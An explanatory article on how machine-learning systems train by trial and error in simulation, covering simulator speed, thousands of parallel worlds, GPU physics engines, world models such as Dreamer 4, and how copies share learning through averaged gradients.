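# Speed, parallelism and tirelessness in machine learning: how machines train by trial and error in simulation

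## Trial-and-error learning, simulation and the three advantages

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. The program tries something, receives a number that grades the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high numbers. Engineers use the method to teach robots to walk and programs to play games, and more recently to improve language models that carry out tasks on a computer. Learning this way often takes millions of tries, so most of the practice happens in a simulator, a program that imitates the part of the world where the learner has to act.

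A program practising in a simulator has three advantages over a person practising in a gym or at a piano. Simulated time can pass faster than real time. Thousands of copies can practise at once and pool what they learn. The practice can also go on day and night. These advantages have different causes and different limits, and none of them guarantees that the program learns much from an hour of practice.

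### A robot learning to stand

A first example is teaching a robot to get up off the floor. In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) trace the problem back to 1998, when Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya tackled it with a two-jointed robot that moved only in two dimensions. In *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025) taught the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid 1.32 metres tall with 23 motorised joints, to stand up from flat ground, from a platform, from against a wall and from a slope.

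Fifty times per simulated second, the program reads the robot's tilt, its joint angles and how fast they are changing, then picks a small change of angle for each joint. Each round of observing, acting and receiving the result is called a step, so a step lasts 0.02 simulated seconds. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. Here, as in nearly all current work, it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so at first the robot thrashes about on the floor.

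After every step the computer calculates a reward, a number that grades the result. Huang and colleagues give the full reward for height once the head is at least a metre above the ground, and progressively less below that. They also reward an upright trunk and subtract points for jerky motion and high joint torques. Each attempt, or episode, lasts 500 steps, or ten seconds. It counts as a success if the robot's body rises past a target height and stays there until the episode ends.

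The policy has to collect reward over the whole episode and not just at the next step. Getting up shows why: as He and colleagues point out, the torso first has to tilt down for seconds before it can come up, and a policy tuned only for immediate height would never do that. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, a sum of all the coming rewards in which distant ones shrink a little:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

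Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) is a number just under 1. Huang and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps (two seconds) away counts for about 37% of its value.

To learn from this, the program lets the policy act for a while and keeps the record, called a rollout. A second network, the critic, learns alongside the policy to predict the return from any given situation. Where an action turned out better than the critic predicted, the program makes that action more likely in similar situations; where it turned out worse, less likely. Calculus supplies the details in the form of the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights so as to improve the score on the recorded data. An update is one small move in that direction:

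new weights = old weights + α × gradient

The factor α is small because the gradient is reliable only close to the current weights. The algorithm in this example, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adds a safeguard by giving an update no extra credit for moving the probability of a recorded action more than 20% from its value when the program gathered the data.

Huang and colleagues run 4,096 copies of this scene side by side. Each copy, called a world here (papers usually say "environment"), contains one simulated robot on its patch of ground. Every world contributes 50 steps, or one second of practice, which gives the program 204,800 steps, or 68 minutes of simulated time, to learn from. The program splits these steps into four parts and goes through them five times, updating after each part, which makes 20 updates before it gathers fresh data. One second is only a tenth of an episode,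 so the critic estimates how the rest would have gone, and the program can update without knowing whether the robot ends up on its feet. He and colleagues also used 4,096 worlds, and so does *ROOF* (2026), on robots getting up beneath an obstacle, so this seems to be about the normal scale for the task.

### What the simulator does

A simulator for robots stores the position and speed of every body part and uses the forces at work to calculate where everything will be a moment later. He et al. calculate the physics 1,000 times per simulated second, or twenty times for every step of the policy, because a robot getting up may touch the ground with almost any part of its body and the simulator has to calculate each contact correctly.

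The main reason to go to this trouble is what the alternative would cost. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) puts the need at tens of millions of steps for a stable walk, and at months of continuous operation if a physical robot had to take them all, with worn parts, bad falls and a person standing by to set the machine upright. (The motion itself would take less. At 0.02 seconds a step, 50 million steps come to under twelve days, so presumably resets and repairs account for much of the rest.)

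A simulator also lets researchers help a robot in ways that would be awkward in a laboratory. Early in training, Huang and colleagues pull the robot upward with a force of 200 newtons once its trunk is nearly vertical, and they reduce the force by 20 newtons each time the robot ends an episode with its head high enough. Without the pull, the policy failed to stand on three of the four terrains. This gain is separate from those due to speed or parallelism.

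### The experience rate

Speed means that more than one second can pass in a world during one second of wall-clock time, that is, time as it passes for the people waiting for the training to finish. Call that ratio k, the speed-up per world. Parallelism means that some number N of worlds run at once. Tirelessness means that practice can fill the whole day, and u is the fraction of the day that it does fill. Multiplying them gives the total simulated time that all the copies live through per unit of wall-clock time:

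experience rate = k × N × u

A person has k = 1 and N = 1, and a u well below 1, since people tire and have to sleep.

In a hypothetical example, a person practises six hours a day, and a program runs 1,000 simulated worlds around the clock at ten times real speed.

| | Person | Program | Program's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed-up per world, k | 1 | 10 | 10× |
| Number of worlds, N | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000× |
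| Fraction of the day, u | 0.25 | 1 | 4× |
| Experience rate | 0.25 | 10,000 | 40,000× |

In one day the program collects 10,000 days of experience, about 27 years. The person would need 40,000 days, or roughly 110 years, to practise for as many hours. Most of the gap comes from the copies. Tirelessness can never contribute very much, because u cannot exceed 1. Compared with someone who practises six hours a day, it multiplies practice time by at most four. The formula does not limit k and N, but in practice they use the same hardware, and worlds that share a processor slow one another down.

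Real runs can look much less impressive than the invented one. Spraggett (2025), in *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, trained small simulated humanoids to get up, using 16 worlds and steps of 0.05 seconds. Each policy took 600,000 steps and about an hour and a half on a desktop computer. If 600,000 is the total across all the worlds, as is usual, that is eight hours and twenty minutes of practice, and an experience rate of about 5.6. Dividing by 16 gives a k of 0.35, so each robot practised at about a third of real speed, and the whole gain came from having sixteen of them. The hour and a half includes the time the computer spent updating the weights, so the physics alone probably ran faster than this.

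Papers mostly report training in steps rather than hours, and comparisons can mislead because step lengths vary. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot trains for 16 million steps of 0.01 seconds, or 44 hours, while two simpler bodies train for half as many steps but 111 hours, because their steps are five times as long. He and colleagues report about 5 billion "simulation steps" for the first stage of their training. If those are steps of the policy, the robots practised for a little over three years in total. If they are ticks of the physics calculation, the total is 58 days.

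### Experience is not skill

The formula counts hours of practice. Nothing in it describes how much a learner gets out of an hour, and that varies enormously.

Huang and colleagues trained a policy to stand up using several critics, one for each group of reward terms. It succeeded in 94% to 99.8% of simulated attempts, depending on the terrain. With a single critic and the same reward terms, the success rate was zero on every terrain, even though training still ran in thousands of simulated worlds.

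The choice of what to practise also matters. Spraggett found that policies trained only on NUGUS, the tallest of his seven robots, got it to stand up about 20% of the time. Policies trained on a mix of six robots succeeded 81% of the time on NUGUS, even though only about a sixth of their episodes can have involved it. The mix apparently helped because some of the other robots were easier to learn from.

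PPO discards its rollouts after a few passes. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) compared it with two methods that store old rollouts and learn from them again. Each method ran 16,384 worlds on the same four graphics cards, and the two that reuse data learned a full dance routine much faster than PPO did.

A high experience rate may therefore only compensate for a learner that learns little from each hour of experience. *SafeExplorer* contrasts its own training budgets with the roughly 20 minutes of real-world practice that Smith and colleagues reported for a robot. Even the 44-hour budget is more than 100 times as long. The methods and tasks differ, so the ratio is not a precise measure, but it is a reason not to treat an experience rate as a rate of learning.

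### Earlier lists of machine advantages

Writers on the future of AI had described all three advantages before anyone trained humanoids in thousands of simulated worlds, though they were mostly thinking of more ambitious systems than a robot that can stand. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) asked what minds that run on computers could do that people can't, whether those minds were designed from scratch or copied from human brains.

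He separated serial speed from parallel speed, which is the distinction between k and N. On serial speed he observed that small differences add up: a mind that runs 10% faster than another gains more than a month over a year. On parallel speed he was more cautious, and cited Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a job can run in parallel, then n processors speed the job up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

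If 95% of a training run can be parallelised, 4,096 processors make it only about 20 times faster, because the remaining 5% takes as long as before. Sotala also cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's reply that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems, and that the parallel part is usually what grows. Both points apply to simulated practice, where adding worlds multiplies the experience but does not necessarily shorten training in proportion.

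Sotala also listed copying and freedom from fatigue as advantages. A human worker takes two or three decades to raise, whereas a copy of a digital mind needs only the hardware to run it, and once one mind has mastered a skill, it could pass that skill to the others. He thought a designed mind might not need boredom or mental fatigue. A copied human brain would, but its operators could save a snapshot of it while rested and restore that snapshot whenever the running copy began to tire. Today's policies are designed rather than copied from brains, and they do not tire during long runs.

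Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten advantages, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Four of them bear on training. Bostrom compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at 2 billion cycles a second, a difference of seven orders of magnitude. He noted that software is easy to duplicate, and that a billion copies of a program could synchronise every so often, so that each has whatever any of them learned in the past hour. He also noted that brains tire after a few hours of work, while microprocessors don't. The difference in speed between neurons and processors doesn't determine k, because simulating one second of a robot's operation may take billions of cycles. Spraggett's worlds, for example, ran slower than real time on a fast modern processor.

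The most recent list is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind. It describes six advantages of digital intelligence over biological intelligence, three of which matter here. One is internal processing speed, which the paper says includes both faster sequential computation and more parallel computation. Another is lossless replication, which means that a copy includes the original's memory as well as its code. Operators can start, pause and resume these copies as needed. The third is high-bandwidth sharing of experience. Copies can share their records or, if they are alike enough, an average of their gradients. Genewein and colleagues warn that a record of what another agent saw and did is sometimes not enough to work out what its actions caused.

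Their table omits freedom from fatigue, probably because it covers only advantages that grow with more computing power, and u cannot exceed 1 however much hardware is added.

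## How a simulator produces experience faster than real time

A simulated robot leg reaches its new position as soon as the computer has calculated it, while a physical leg takes time to swing forward however fast its computer is. The speed-up per world, k, therefore depends on how long the computer needs for each step. If a step covers 0.02 simulated seconds and the computer needs 0.002 seconds to calculate it, k is 10. If the computer needs 0.04 seconds, k is 0.5 and the robot moves in slow motion. Many of the fastest training runs have a k below 1 and make up for it by running many worlds at once.

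### What a step costs

In each step, the program reads the robot's state, runs the policy to get an action, advances the physics, and calculates the reward and the next observation. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, timed these parts while teaching ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to cross rough ground and climb stairs. The physics took the longest, followed by the observations and rewards. Running the policy took nearly the same time regardless of the number of robots.

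A physics engine moves forward in slices of fixed length, and a step may contain several of them. Longer slices take less computation but are less accurate. A foot moving at two metres per second travels a centimetre in 0.005 seconds, so it can be up to a centimetre inside the floor before the engine calculates any force to stop it. Rudin and colleagues wanted slices as long as possible and chose 0.005 seconds, or four slices per step, because their model of the robot's motors became unstable with longer ones. To train robots to get up off the floor, He and colleagues used 1,000 slices per simulated second, five times as many.

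Handling contacts takes up much of the computation in each slice. The engine has to find out which bodies touch, then find forces that stop them from passing through one another. A push at the foot changes the load at the knee, so the engine has to solve for all the forces together, usually by repeated approximation. Rudin and colleagues saved time by letting only the feet, shanks, knees and trunk collide with anything, and by building the ground from coarse triangles. They also spread the robots out, because their engine checked for collisions between neighbours, even though it ignored any it found. The physics calculations took about twice as long in the first minutes of training as at the end, because by then the robots had dispersed and mostly stopped falling over.

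Rendering images requires additional computation. The ANYmal policy needed no images, since it received joint angles, velocities and 108 measured ground heights. A policy that learns from a camera needs a new image at every step in every world. Tao, Xiang and colleagues present a simulator called ManiSkill3 in *Demonstrating GPU Parallelized Robot Simulation and Rendering for Generalizable Embodied AI*. It renders these images in parallel as well as calculating the physics. Most published speed figures leave out rendering.

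Engineers can reduce the computation by accepting less accurate physics, with longer time slices, fewer rounds of approximation or fewer bodies that can touch. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared seven current simulators with a physical experiment. They rolled a steel ball down a ramp into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each two centimetres wide, and recorded where the cubes lay after five seconds. They did this sixteen times, then set up the same scene in each simulator with the measured masses and friction. They defined the error as the average distance the simulated cubes would have to move to match the real ones. It was 2.5 cm for ManiSkill and 5.4 cm for Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's current robot simulator, with four others in between. The seventh, Madrona, had an error of 212 cm because its method of calculating contacts produced too little friction, and the cubes slid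 far across the floor.

In a separate test with falling cubes, slower simulators were not always more accurate. Madrona ran the most worlds and had the highest throughput, but Isaac Lab came within 2% of that throughput with a fortieth of Madrona's error. MuJoCo Playground was by far the slowest, but only second best for accuracy.

Worlds with identical starting conditions didn't always stay identical. In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, the cubes in one world came to rest on average four to five centimetres from those in another world of the same run. For ManiSkill, that is nearly twice its error against the real cubes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to rounding. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits, and collisions magnify the difference. In MuJoCo Warp, even repeating the whole run gave a different result, which makes experiments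 harder to reproduce.

### Moving the physics onto the graphics processor

For years robot simulators ran on ordinary processors (CPUs), typically with one simulated world per core, so running more worlds required more cores. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Makoviychuk and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier projects that used 1,440 cores to teach a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes and more than 6,000 to teach a robot hand to handle objects. Liang and colleagues taught a humanoid to run in under 20 minutes with one CPU core and one graphics processor (GPU).

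GPUs have thousands of small arithmetic units, built to do the same calculation for many pixels at once, and they can do the same for many robots. Liang and colleagues put all their humanoids into one shared simulation, so that a single command to the GPU moved them all forward. Each command has a fixed start-up time. With only a few humanoids, start-up takes up most of the time, so adding more humanoids takes almost no extra time. Total throughput stopped rising at around 750 humanoids, when the GPU was calculating 60,000 slices a second. Each slice covered 1/120 of a second, so the experience rate was about 500, and k was about 0.67. Doubling the number of humanoids beyond that point would have roughly halved the speed of each.

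The physics was now fast, but robot states and actions still had to travel between the GPU and a program on the CPU at every step. Rudin and colleagues describe this transfer as the main bottleneck in GPU computing, and cite a finding that it can take up to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. Isaac Gym, a simulator that NVIDIA released in 2021, removed the transfer by keeping the physics, observations, rewards, policy and weight updates in the GPU's memory. Most of today's widely used robot simulators, including Isaac Lab, MuJoCo Playground, ManiSkill3 and Genesis, work the same way.

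By 2026, running both physics and learning on the GPU had become a default that few people questioned. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *UniLab*, argue that the physics doesn't need to be there. When the two share one chip, they compete for it. The researchers moved the physics back to a desktop CPU and left the learning on the GPU, so the CPU gathers the next rollouts while the GPU learns from earlier ones. Training finished 3 to 10 times faster on the same machine.

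The gain depended on the learning algorithm. Standard PPO has to wait for fresh rollouts before it can update, so the two chips mostly take turns, and Jia and colleagues found almost no difference: about 109 minutes with their system, against 111 to 120 with physics on the GPU. The large gains came with methods that can learn from older data. This pattern fits their explanation, as does a control experiment in which they connected their scheduling software to a GPU simulator. Each training cycle got longer because simulation and learning were again competing for the same chip. In another test, they changed only how and when stored experience reached the GPU, which cut a run from 101 seconds to 85.

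They also think CPUs suit some physics better. GPUs work best on regular calculations of a fixed size, but the number of contacts in a simulation changes from moment to moment, especially when a robot hand turns an object over. CPUs have also become fast enough for the job. Even Apple's A18 Pro, a phone chip, simulated a small four-legged robot at more than 55,000 steps a second.

Jia and colleagues compare one CPU with one GPU, and they expect smaller gains where rendering dominates or where many GPUs work together. They do not call GPU simulation obsolete. Still, their results suggest that the 2021 design was fast largely because it removed waiting, and that other designs can remove it too.

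### Thirty-four days of walking in twenty minutes

The ANYmal run of Rudin and colleagues is a good one to work through, because they give every number it takes. They trained 4,096 robots at once on a single GPU. Each robot took 24 steps between updates of the policy, there were 1,500 such rounds, and a step lasted 0.02 seconds:

4,096 × 24 × 1,500 = 147,456,000 steps

147,456,000 × 0.02 s = 2,949,120 s, or about 34 days

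Training took just under 20 minutes (1,200 seconds). Together, the robots therefore collected at least 2,949,120 / 1,200, or about 2,460, seconds of practice per second of real time, which is about 41 minutes.

For a single robot the sum looks quite different:

24 × 1,500 × 0.02 s = 720 s, or 12 minutes

Twelve minutes of walking in twenty minutes of training makes k about 0.6. "Under 20 minutes" leaves room for a slightly higher value, but k would reach 1 only if the whole run had finished in twelve. So each robot practised more slowly than a real one would have, and the entire gain came from having 4,096 of them. Someone watching one of them on a screen during training would have seen it walk in slow motion. (As in Spraggett's run, the total includes the time spent on weight updates.)

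Training still took less time than it had for earlier systems. Rudin and colleagues list systems for walking over difficult ground that trained for 12, 82, 88 and 120 hours, though on tasks that differ in detail. Shorter runs also let researchers try more ideas in a week, since rewards and settings usually need many rounds of adjustment, each with a new training run.

A low k did no harm for ANYmal, since an episode lasted at most 20 seconds. It matters more when episodes are long, because the steps of an episode have to happen in order and extra worlds can't shorten it. At a k of 0.6, an hour-long game takes 100 minutes to finish, however many copies run at once. A critic can estimate the outcome earlier, but it also needs finished games to learn from.

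### The Genesis frame rate

Published speed figures seldom separate k from N, so readers can easily mistake the combined speedup for the speed of a single simulated robot. The Decoder's *"Genesis" speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430,000x faster than reality* covered the Genesis simulator, launched in December 2024, and reported 43 million frames per second in simple scenes. The project's tutorial gets this figure by running 30,000 robot arms at once, so each arm runs at about 14 times real time (k). That is a high value, but most of the 430,000-fold speedup comes from the number of arms.

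The release figure for Genesis also came from an arm under static control, meaning it was holding still. The developers confirmed this in a detailed reply to a blog post that argued Genesis was 150 times slower than advertised, and they published new benchmarks and their testing scripts. An arm that holds still touches nothing, so the engine has very little to solve. Commenters had also noticed small print on a comparison video about an option called "hibernation", which appears to skip bodies that have come to rest. These conditions don't make the figure false, but they differ from training, where a policy moves its robot about, often wildly.

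The project's documentation, in *Why a new simulator*, still gives speeds 10 to 80 times those of other GPU simulators, with no loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues provide an independent check. They ran each simulator with as many worlds as it could handle on one mid-range gaming GPU, with slices of 0.01 seconds and no rendering. In one scene a robot arm made random movements; in the other, a stack of 27 cubes fell to the ground. Multiplying their frame rates by 0.01 gives the experience rate, and dividing that by the number of worlds gives k:

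| Simulator | Arm: worlds | Arm: experience rate | Arm: k | Cubes: worlds | Cubes: experience rate | Cubes: k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genesis | 131,072 | 111,240 | 0.85 | 2,048 | 223 | 0.11 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 524,288 | 35,410 | 0.07 | 2,048 | 1,660 | 0.81 |
| MJX | 524,288 | 19,050 | 0.04 | 512 | 53 | 0.10 |
| Isaac Lab | 32,768 | 18,510 | 0.56 | 4,096 | 4,719 | 1.15 |
| ManiSkill | 32,768 | 1,490 | 0.05 | 4,096 | 738 | 0.18 |
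| MuJoCo Playground | 131,072 | 1,350 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Madrona | not supported | | | 262,144 | 4,811 | 0.02 |

With the moving arm, Genesis was the fastest, at about 3 times the speed of MuJoCo Warp, 6 times that of Isaac Lab and MJX, and 75 times that of ManiSkill. With the cubes, it dropped to fifth place, and Isaac Lab was 21 times faster. Genesis ran about 500 times slower with cubes than with arms, so a frame rate means little without a description of the scene. Contacts may not explain all of the slowdown, because the cube scene also has more bodies.

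Only one of the thirteen values of k is above 1. These values are for the maximum number of worlds, and with fewer worlds, each would probably run faster. The tests used version 0.3.11 of Genesis, and Genesis AI's *The role of simulation in scalable robotics* has since described a version 1.0, so the ranking may have changed.

### Gran Turismo, where k is exactly 1

Some simulators can't run faster than real time. Gran Turismo is a realistic car-racing game for Sony's PlayStation consoles. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy called GT Sophy to race in it. The game ran only on the consoles and only in real time, so simulating a lap of about 114 seconds took just as long.

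That left the number of cars as the way to gather experience faster. Each console ran a race with up to 20 cars, and one policy could drive all of them. Ten consoles could therefore run 200 cars, for an experience rate of 200 if the cars never stopped. Wurman and colleagues report more than 45,000 hours of driving, or about five years, over nine or more days. This fits well, since 45,000 hours shared among 200 cars is 9.4 days each.

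GT Sophy learned to get round the track within a few hours. Within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in a large set of recorded lap times, and it spent the rest of its training gaining tenths of a second. On one track Wurman and colleagues repeated the training fifteen times, and every run ended up faster than the best human. Most took about ten days and the slowest took 25. In races against four of the world's best players, GT Sophy's team lost on points in July 2021 and won 104 to 52 that October, as Sony AI recounts in *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). GT Sophy gathered experience at about a twelfth of the rate of the ANYmal run, and none of its cars drove faster than real time.

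The restriction slowed training, and still does. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), training an agent of production quality takes about ten days with one GPU and a dozen consoles. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) used 20 consoles to gather data for an agent that drives from camera images, and fetching those images over the network caused further delays. Sony AI eventually had access to more than 1,000 consoles, but used them largely to test many ideas at the same time. Driving simulators written for training, such as Gigaflow, don't have this restriction.

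### Simulators that are neural networks

In all the simulators above, people wrote the rules for how the world changes, but a neural network can also learn such rules from recordings. This kind of network, called a world model, takes in the recent past and an action and predicts what the learner would observe next. A program can use it as a simulator by feeding each prediction back in to get the next one.

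*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes a world model called Dreamer 4 for the video game Minecraft. The model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play, including the players' key presses and mouse movements. One part of the network compresses each video frame into a set of numbers. Another part uses the numbers for the last 9.6 seconds and the player's action to produce the numbers for a plausible next frame. It starts with random noise and removes the noise in four passes.

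The policy then practises inside this model. Hafner and colleagues first taught it to imitate the recorded players, and taught the network to predict when a player had completed a task, which supplies the reward. They then started rollouts from moments in the recordings, let the model generate what followed, and improved the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy did not play the real game until they tested whether it could find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 found one in about seven of 1,000 hour-long attempts (0.7%). Nobody had done this before from recordings alone. It reached an earlier stage, making an iron pickaxe, in 29% of attempts, compared with 11% for a policy that started from a large pretrained vision-language model and learned only by imitation.

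Dreamer 4 generates 21 frames per second on an H100, one of the most powerful GPUs of its time. Minecraft runs at 20, so k is about 1.05. A straightforward version with 64 passes per frame generated only 0.8 frames per second. Cutting the passes to four raised that to 9, and a leaner network design raised it to 21.

Hafner and colleagues also asked a human player to attempt 16 tasks inside several Minecraft models, such as building a small wall or rowing a boat:

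| Model | Frames per second | k | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lucid-v1 | 44 | 2.2 | 0 of 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 21 | 1.05 | 14 of 16 |
| Oasis (small) | 20 | 1.0 | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (large) | about 5 | 0.25 | 5 of 16 |

The fastest model, large Oasis, was useless for this purpose because soon after a player placed a few blocks, whole structures appeared that nobody had built. A policy trained in it would learn to play a game that behaves differently from the real one.

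World models are slow because of how much they compute. A physics engine updates a few dozen numbers per robot. Dreamer 4 generates a whole picture, passing about 256 pieces of it through 1.6 billion weights four times, or roughly three trillion arithmetic operations per frame. Liang and colleagues got 500 seconds of humanoid practice per second from a GPU two generations older. The speeds differ by a factor of hundreds, though the comparison is a little unfair because Liang's robots needed no images and a world model can also generate several rollouts in parallel. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) identify two main obstacles to using video models on a large scale: slow generation and model errors that make rollouts unreliable.

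A world model can cover situations that nobody has programmed. When Hafner and colleagues withheld the players' actions from all but 100 hours of the recordings, the model responded to actions nearly as accurately as one given all the actions by one measure of image quality, and 85% as well by another. It had learned mostly from video without recorded actions, which is far easier to obtain. It also responded sensibly to actions in two regions of the game for which its training data included video but no actions.

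Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, generates a world from a written description. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, it runs at 24 frames per second and stays consistent for a few minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute. A user can type in a change of weather or a new character while it runs. The developers gave an existing agent goals to reach in these worlds, to test whether agents could train there in future. They report that agents can perform only a narrow range of actions, that several agents in one world interact poorly, and that a session can't last for hours. In January 2026 Google opened the model to paying subscribers in the United States (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). In February the driverless-car company Waymo adapted it to generate rare traffic situations for training its cars, according to the encyclopedia article *Genie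 (world model)*. Such situations are hard to collect on the road, and somebody would otherwise have to build each one by hand.

During 2026 several groups trained robot policies inside world models and then tested them on physical robots. In *WEVO* (2026), a policy that practised in a video model reached an average success rate of 75% on three tasks, compared with 48% for reinforcement learning on the robot with the same real data. The video model allowed 480 further attempts without using the robot. Training in a hand-built simulator lowered the success rate on all three tasks, apparently because the policy came to rely on details of the simulator's images that don't match real camera images. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports an average gain of 20 percentage points across four tasks, using a model trained on only 80 recordings of the robot.

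Other results are more mixed. *Physical Canvas* (2026), whose model predicts touch as well as vision, raised one policy's average success from 59% to 71%. A weaker policy went from 11% to 19% and never succeeded on two of its four tasks. The quality of the model seems to matter a good deal. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), a model that followed the robot's commands more faithfully produced policies 12 to 24 points better than those from an existing model. On two of the four tasks, the existing model gave no improvement or made the policy worse. *WEVO* and *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* used only 20 to 25 attempts per task, so an individual success rate could easily be off by ten points.

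*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) and *WEVO* reached different results because they tested policies differently. In *WorldArena 2.0*, policies that practised in each of seven world models improved, on one task from 44% to as much as 75%, but policies that had practised in the hand-written simulator did better. *WorldArena 2.0* scored the policies in that same simulator, where its physics is correct by definition. *WEVO* scored them on a real robot, where a model trained on recordings of that robot was probably more accurate than the simulator.

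## How many parallel copies train one learner

Thousands of simulated worlds produce separate records of experience, which are all used to train a single policy. Most large systems divide the work between actors, which run the policy in the worlds and gather rollouts, and a learner, which calculates gradients from the rollouts and updates the policy's weights. On one graphics card, the actors and learner may be parts of the same program that take turns, as in the ANYmal run. Larger systems run them as separate processes, often on separate machines.

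Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, describe a system with separate machines, which they trained on Atari video games and on tasks in three-dimensional mazes. One cycle goes like this:

1. Each actor fetches the latest weights from the learner.
2. The actor runs the policy in its own world for a fixed number of steps. It records the observations, actions and rewards, and also how probable the policy made each action.
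3. The actor puts this rollout in a queue for the learner.
4. The learner takes a batch of rollouts from many actors and calculates a gradient. If the learner consists of several GPUs, each one works on a share of the data and they average their gradients.
5. The learner updates the weights, and the cycle starts again.

In an older design called A3C, each worker calculated its own gradients and sent them to a central server. IMPALA's actors send rollouts instead, so one GPU can process thousands of steps together. With a single learner GPU, IMPALA took about ten hours to reach a score that A3C was approaching after seven and a half days.

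### Averaging gradients

Suppose N copies have identical weights w, and each one calculates a score on its own, equally large share of the data. The score on all the data is the mean of these scores, and calculus allows the gradient of a sum to be taken term by term:

score(w) = [score₁(w) + … + score_N(w)] / N

gradient(w) = [gradient₁(w) + … + gradient_N(w)] / N

The mean of the N gradients therefore equals the gradient that one machine would have computed from all the data. (Papers usually write this in terms of the loss, which is a score with the sign reversed.) IMPALA's results are consistent with this. When Espeholt and colleagues went from one learner GPU to eight, throughput rose from 30,000 to 210,000 frames a second. After the same number of steps, the final score was practically the same, at 49.1% of human level with eight GPUs and 49.4% with one.

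Copies can average their weights instead of their gradients. If every copy makes one simple update from the same starting point, the mean of the new weights is w plus α times the mean gradient, the same result as averaging the gradients. If the copies make more updates before averaging, the match is no longer exact, because each copy calculates its later gradients at its own weights. The error is small while the copies' weights are close together.

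Averaging copies whose weights are far apart can produce a network that performs much worse than any of them. For example, a network with a single weight w and the score −(w² − 1)² reaches the best possible score, 0, at both w = 1 and w = −1. If one copy settles on 1 and another on −1, their average is w = 0, which scores −1, the lowest score between those two points. Large networks have a great many equivalent solutions like these, because swapping two units together with their connections leaves the output unchanged.

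Averaging after every update avoids the problem but takes a lot of communication. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives the example of a language model with 32 billion weights, whose gradient takes up 128 GB. Four machines that average their gradients therefore have to move hundreds of gigabytes per round. Some systems let the copies drift for several updates and then average their total changes, which only approximates averaging after every update.

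### Hinton's comparison with people

Geoffrey Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, argues that this kind of sharing gives digital minds an enormous advantage over biological ones. Hinton is a Nobel laureate in physics who helped introduce backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in a neural network. He points out that any suitable computer can run a given set of weights, so thousands of copies can study different data and average their changes. Every brain is wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be useless to another. A student has to adjust their own connections until they produce what the teacher produces, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

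A sentence contains only about 100 bits of information, according to a summary of one of Hinton's talks in TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*. In an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average. That would equal ten billion sentences, or some 1,600 years of talking at one sentence every five seconds. The abstract of his 2025 lecture, in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, gives a lower figure, calling the copies "millions of times more efficient".

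Much of that trillion-bit message may be redundant, though. Lin (2017) found in *Deep Gradient Compression* that 99.9% of the gradient data exchanged in distributed training was unnecessary. Compressing the data by a factor of 270 to 600 did not reduce accuracy, and for one image-recognition network the message shrank from 97 MB to 0.35 MB. These networks learned from fixed datasets, not by trial and error.

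Recent work on reinforcement learning for language models finds something similar in the weights that the learner sends to its actors. Most weights are the same after an update as before it, apparently because the changes are too small to survive rounding to 16 bits. In one run spread over distant sites, sending a 62 GB model took 14 minutes a round on average. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a method that sends only the weights that changed, with their positions. The actors end up with exactly the same model, with about a hundredth of the communication. For a 62 GB model that would be around 5 billion bits, which would cut Hinton's 1,600 years of talking to about eight.

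Eight years of talking per exchange is still a very large advantage, but it probably overstates the advantage in learning. A gradient can't contain more about the world than the rollouts behind it, and if a thousand robots all discover that ice is slippery, their gradients largely repeat one another. A sentence may also condense years of someone's experience. "Check the fuse first" is worth far more to an apprentice than 100 random bits. The advantage looks most secure for skills that people can't put into words, like keeping one's balance, because a copy can receive in full the adjustments that a coach can't pass on.

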